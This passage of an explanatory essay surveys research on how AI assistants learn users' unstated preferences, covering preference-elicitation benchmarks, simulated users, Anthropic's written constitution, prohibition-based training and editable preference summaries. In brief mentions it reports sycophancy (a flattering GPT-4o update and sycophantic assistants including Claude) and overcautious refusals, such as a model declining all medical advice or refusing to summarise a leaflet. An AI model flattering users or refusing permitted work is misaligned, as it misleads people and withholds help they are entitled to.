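Much less of the improvement seems to have been specific to each user. In a check that covered five users, a user's own direction beat directions taken from other users by only 32 to 72 points with the smaller assistant and 37 to 105 with the larger one. If these ratings are comparable with the main ones, most of the gain came from something the simulated users had in common, which the model might have learned anyway from comparisons pooled across users. One possible reason is that a language model playing 40 people may make similar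 requests in every role.

Learning from use also doesn't filter out preferences that people would reject on reflection. Wang and colleagues warn that users may favour flattery or unwarranted confidence, and users' thumbs-up ratings had already contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### Finding out what users leave out

An assistant can ask about a user's preferences instead of waiting to be corrected. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, measured how well assistants do this. They gave GPT-4o a hidden list of preferences and had it play a user who answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. In the main tasks, the assistant could ask one question per turn for up to ten turns. After each turn, the assistant wrote a complete answer, and GPT-4o judged whether it satisfied every preference on the list.

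One simulated user wanted restaurant tips for Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B first asked about regions of India, local dishes and festivals, and asked about dietary restrictions only in its fifth question.

Success rates ranged from 32% to 98% across the benchmark, which also included personalised summaries and a version of Twenty Questions. Assistants generally did worse when the user had more hidden preferences. All four assistants were small or are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

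Other benchmarks require an assistant to infer preferences from past behaviour. In one part of PersonaMem-v2, the user never states the preference, and the clues to it are scattered over many conversations. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Ke, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this test along with two others, PersonaMem and PrefEval. In PrefEval, the user states or implies a preference and, after a long stretch of unrelated talk, asks a question to which the preference matters.

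On PrefEval's implied preferences, Qwen2.5-7B scored 30.8% with the whole history in its prompt and 37.7% with the history organised as a graph of linked facts. Gemma3-4B, another small model, scored 69.7% with the same kind of graph, so the score depends heavily on the underlying model. Ke and colleagues' own method, which compresses the history into the model's internal numbers, averaged 72.3% across PersonaMem and PrefEval with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 61.1% for the best earlier method. They report that it helped most with implicit preferences and long histories. Wang and colleagues used a different set-up, in which the newer Qwen3-8B scored 68.8% on PrefEval without steering and 76.4% with it.

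A stated preference may also point to a deeper one. In *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who isn't comfortable sharing their real-time location but wants to keep their family updated. An assistant could suggest a service that sends a map pin on arrival. This respects the stated preference, but Li and colleagues argue that it violates a deeper wish for privacy, because the pins add up to a log of the person's movements.

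On their benchmark of such cases, Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.0% without help, 59.7% when prompted to reason step by step, and 84.7% after training with their method. The gain from prompting alone suggests that the model could already make many of these inferences but usually didn't. The gain from training is harder to interpret. Language models playing a panel of experts produced the reasoning in the dataset, and a language model graded it, so the trained model may have learned to reason like the panel. When people rated conversations from another dataset, the trained model averaged 3.92 out of 5 and the prompted one 3.72. The inferred preferences may also be wrong, since the person in the example might be happy with the map pin.

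### What simulated users can't show

In Tsaknakis and colleagues' main tasks, the simulated user is given written preferences, which the assistant isn't told but can learn by asking. These preferences therefore can't be tacit, and they never change. The simulated user also won't choose a flattering answer that it later regrets. A high score on this benchmark would show that an assistant can find out what a cooperative person already knows they want.

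The LinkedIn profiles have a different weakness. They list people's jobs and education but contain nothing explicit about how they like their answers, so both the language model playing an accountant and the judge have to guess what an accountant would prefer. If both models rely on the same stereotype, a method could earn a high rating by matching it, even if the real accountant would want something else.

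Using GPT-4o as both user and judge carries a similar risk, because the judge may overlook the same things as the user. Real people also give up on a bad answer without explaining why, or accept one because they are tired of correcting it. To test a method like UPSHIFT properly, researchers would need to have it learn from real users' conversations, then ask those users weeks later which answers they prefer.

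### Training on written principles

Some developers write down much of what they want from a model. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic has used since 2023, the model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles (Fortune, 2026). Suppose one principle is to mention any risk of serious injury. The model drafts a summary of the leaflet, checks it against the principle, and adds the missing risk of fainting. The developer can then train the model on the revised summary.

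*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic currently intends Claude to behave and lists several Claude models among the contributors. Anthropic said when announcing the document that Claude uses it to produce training data, including material that helps later models learn and understand the text, conversations in which the text might be relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers.

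These rankings can serve the same purpose as labelers' comparisons. A labeler's choice between two summaries reflects the labeler's judgement, whereas Claude's ranking reflects Anthropic's text as Claude interprets it. Even with the written text, the model still has to judge whether a particular sentence is alarming or merely frank.

Anthropic still uses preference data as well. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, includes "preference data used during reinforcement learning" in its description of the training text, but doesn't specify whether people or AI systems supplied those preferences. It also says Anthropic may train on feedback that users send with thumbs and feedback buttons, on chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, and on its employees' use of internal models. Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, has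 a section on crowd workers, which suggests that paid workers still have some part in the process. Claude is therefore not an example of a model trained on written principles without human feedback.

### What gets lost in words

Tacit preferences are the hardest to write down as principles. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues argue that people work out what a value means as they respond to particular situations, so it may be impossible to define the value exactly in advance. Their example is hate speech, which can be a racial slur or a message that contains no offensive word but suggests that certain people don't belong in a community. A rule against slurs would miss the second kind.

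It could also catch the wrong people. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) mentions AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. A labeler might sort all three messages correctly without being able to write a rule that does the same. But Arzberger and colleagues criticise RLHF too, partly because labelers judge answers without knowing the situations of the people who will receive them.

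Edelman and colleagues object to written values mainly because plain text doesn't determine how to apply it. They imagine an assistant with instructions to be helpful, and a student who asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The assistant could give the answers so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. All three are defensible readings of "helpful", and a small change in the wording of the request might change which one a model chooses. Adding "but be safe" after something goes wrong may cause new problems, such as the model refusing to give any medical advice.

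Anthropic responds to this problem by giving reasons. Its earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles, while the new one explains why Anthropic wants each kind of behaviour, in the hope that Claude will apply the reasons to cases nobody foresaw. For example, a rule to mention fainting doesn't cover blurred vision, but a model given the reason, that the father could fall and hurt himself, can work out that blurred vision matters too. Anthropic says it has come to believe that explanations generalise better than rules, but this is an empirical question. It also warns that Claude's outputs may not always match the document.

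The statements developers collect may also be poor guides for a model. When members of the public helped write principles for one, a result was "The AI should be fun", which Edelman and colleagues consider impossible to apply consistently. Political slogans are also a problem because they may express loyalty to a group more than a considered view.

Edelman and colleagues describe an alternative in which a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model tries to find out what each person thinks deserves attention in that case. Someone who can't say how gentle a leaflet summary should be may still be able to say that they check whether the father would know when to call a doctor. The interview puts part of a tacit preference into words, though it may also help create that preference.

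### What people can inspect and dispute

The main advantage of written principles is that people can read them before a model acts on them. Suppose a model's summary of side effects plays down the risk of fainting. If the developer used only comparisons, it is hard to tell whether labelers wanted this, failed to notice it, or chose gentle wording that the reward model learned to score too highly. If the developer had written an instruction to keep side effects brief for elderly readers, a doctor could object to that sentence. If the instructions required a full warning, the summary would clearly be a mistake. Anthropic similarly says it publishes its constitution so that people can tell intended behaviour from unintended behaviour.

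Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude to comment on the constitution, but Anthropic decides what it contains. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, considers it unclear what the constitution means for the average user. It says the document could be important if it shapes behaviour effectively and becomes part of a wider debate about governing AI.

InstructGPT's labelers interpreted written principles in OpenAI's instructions, so their comparisons already depended on text. Models now interpret some of Anthropic's written principles. This arrangement is easier to scrutinise because the text is public, but it loses some of the reactions that labelers could have to a summary and that nobody had thought to put in the instructions.

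### Are prohibitions easier to learn?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that developers should focus on what people reject. The qualities that make one answer better than another depend on who is asking and why, and they affect each other. The right amount of detail, for example, depends on how much the reader already knows. Errors are simpler, because a wrong dose is wrong for every reader. Each prohibition also permanently rules out some answers, whereas a new comparison only adjusts a ranking. Cheng therefore expects a long enough list of prohibitions to leave only roughly acceptable answers.

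Cheng relies on other researchers' results and ran no new experiments. In one case, models penalised for wrong reasoning but not rewarded for right reasoning did as well on maths tests as models trained with PPO. Another method trained models on rejected answers alone. Cheng's explanation is that a pretrained model can already produce many good answers, so removing the bad ones leaves more probability for the good ones.

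The maths result is good evidence that penalties can be enough when someone can reliably identify errors. It doesn't show that people's prohibitions are easier to learn than their preferences, because a maths answer is right or wrong regardless of what anyone wants. Cheng also cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that Claude is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on preferences, but Claude was one of the five assistants in which they found sycophancy.

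A growing list of prohibitions can also rule out too much. "Don't leave out a serious risk" and "don't frighten the patient" might together exclude every summary of a leaflet. Refusing to write one would break neither rule, but the sender asked for a summary. Cheng accepts that this approach may not work well for helpfulness, creativity and tone, and would still use preference learning for them. Prohibitions therefore suit unstated preferences about facts and safety, but most unstated preferences must still be learned from comparisons. Anthropic's constitution similarly uses a few absolute prohibitions for high-stakes matters, such as helping with a bioweapons attack, and explanations for nearly everything else.

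### Turning choices into words that people can edit

Developers can also derive written principles from comparisons. Inverse Constitutional AI turns a set of comparisons into a short list of principles that explain them. The list might show that labelers favour confident answers, a preference that developers could then remove. But different principles can explain the same choices, so a list may fit the data well without containing anyone's actual reasons.

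Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, ask people directly. Their example is a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student likes small classes, not names near the start of the alphabet. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model treats both as equally plausible reasons for the choice.

The method gets common-sense knowledge from a language model. The language model reads pairs of options, writes reasons for choosing each one, and condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named features, such as emotional depth for films. It then compares the options on each feature, and a statistical fit finds how the feature is encoded in the numbers that represent each option. The method estimates a weight for each feature from a person's choices.

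After each choice, a participant may see what the model infers, for example that they "love" emotional depth and "aren't into" action, and can correct it. The method then picks the weights θ that minimise

loss on the choices + (λ/2) × |θ|² + (μ/2) × |θ − θ̄|²

where θ̄ holds the weights implied by the person's corrections. The λ term keeps the weights small, and μ determines how much the corrections count. Every new choice adds to the loss, so the corrections matter most when there are few choices.

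Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two pre-registered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. Among people who made choices without correcting anything, the named features predicted choices left out of the fitting better than the same number of random features, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

Other participants also corrected the model's inferences. Some could only affirm or remove each one, while others could pick one of five levels, from "skip" to "love". The table shows what the corrections added to the named features. Accuracy is in percentage points. The last two columns show which summary of their preferences people favoured, on a six-point scale where positive numbers mean they favoured the one that used their corrections.

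| Type of correction | Accuracy, dilemmas | Accuracy, films | Summary favoured, dilemmas | Summary favoured, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirm or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 | +0.47 | +1.07 |
| Pick a level | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.64 | +1.37 |

Corrections improved accuracy in three of the four cases. They helped most after only a few choices, and less as choices accumulated. This could be very useful for the leaflet, where the sender might pick the gentle summary and see "you like reassuring text" and "you like short text". By removing one of these, the sender would give the assistant information that the click couldn't.

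The exception is when people affirmed or removed inferences about films. They clearly preferred the summaries based on their corrections, but the corrections didn't make predictions more accurate. They may have endorsed descriptions that sounded right but weren't. Edelman and colleagues warn that a system often can't distinguish what a user would have said unprompted from a suggestion the user accepted. Wu's participants also gave reasons for choices they had never made.

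The test treats people's choices as their true preferences, which leaves another possible explanation. Someone who removes "loves action films" may know that they keep choosing action films and wish they didn't. Their edit would then make predictions of their choices worse while correctly describing what they want. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the researchers also used different settings for the summaries people saw and for the accuracy figures. One way to help separate them would be to show participants their action-film choices and ask whether they stood by them.

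It is also unclear how well the method would work for chatbot answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues found 15 features for these, including conciseness, clarity and emotional resonance, but didn't test them with participants. The features captured about 6% of the variation between answers, compared with roughly 15–17% in the other domains. A low share doesn't rule out good predictions, since the features for films predicted well while capturing only 15%. But it suggests that a short list of named features leaves out more of what distinguishes two chatbot answers than it does in the other domains.

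*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) introduces CLIPR, a system that learns a user's preferences from a short conversation instead of from comparisons. CLIPR looks at examples of the decisions it will face, asks the user about preferences that would affect them, and writes a list of rules. On three sets of ambiguous requests, it chose the preferred action 83%, 48% and 67% of the time, compared with 50%, 28% and 31% for language models with no information about the user. In a study with 30 people, CLIPR also did better than the alternatives, and participants found it less effort than giving feedback continually.

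One participant told CLIPR to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and it wrote the rule "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch". For someone who eats at noon, that rule would start about two hours too early. The participant could read the rule and correct the time, but the same error would be very hard to find inside a reward model.

CLIPR can ask further questions if its accuracy drops, but it accepts a new rule only if the rule does at least as well as the current one on decisions CLIPR has made since the last update. This protects good rules from one confusing reply. When people change their minds, it could also block a rule that fits their new preferences, because that rule may do badly on earlier decisions. Hyk and Saisubramanian designed the system on the assumption that preferences stay stable while it is in use.
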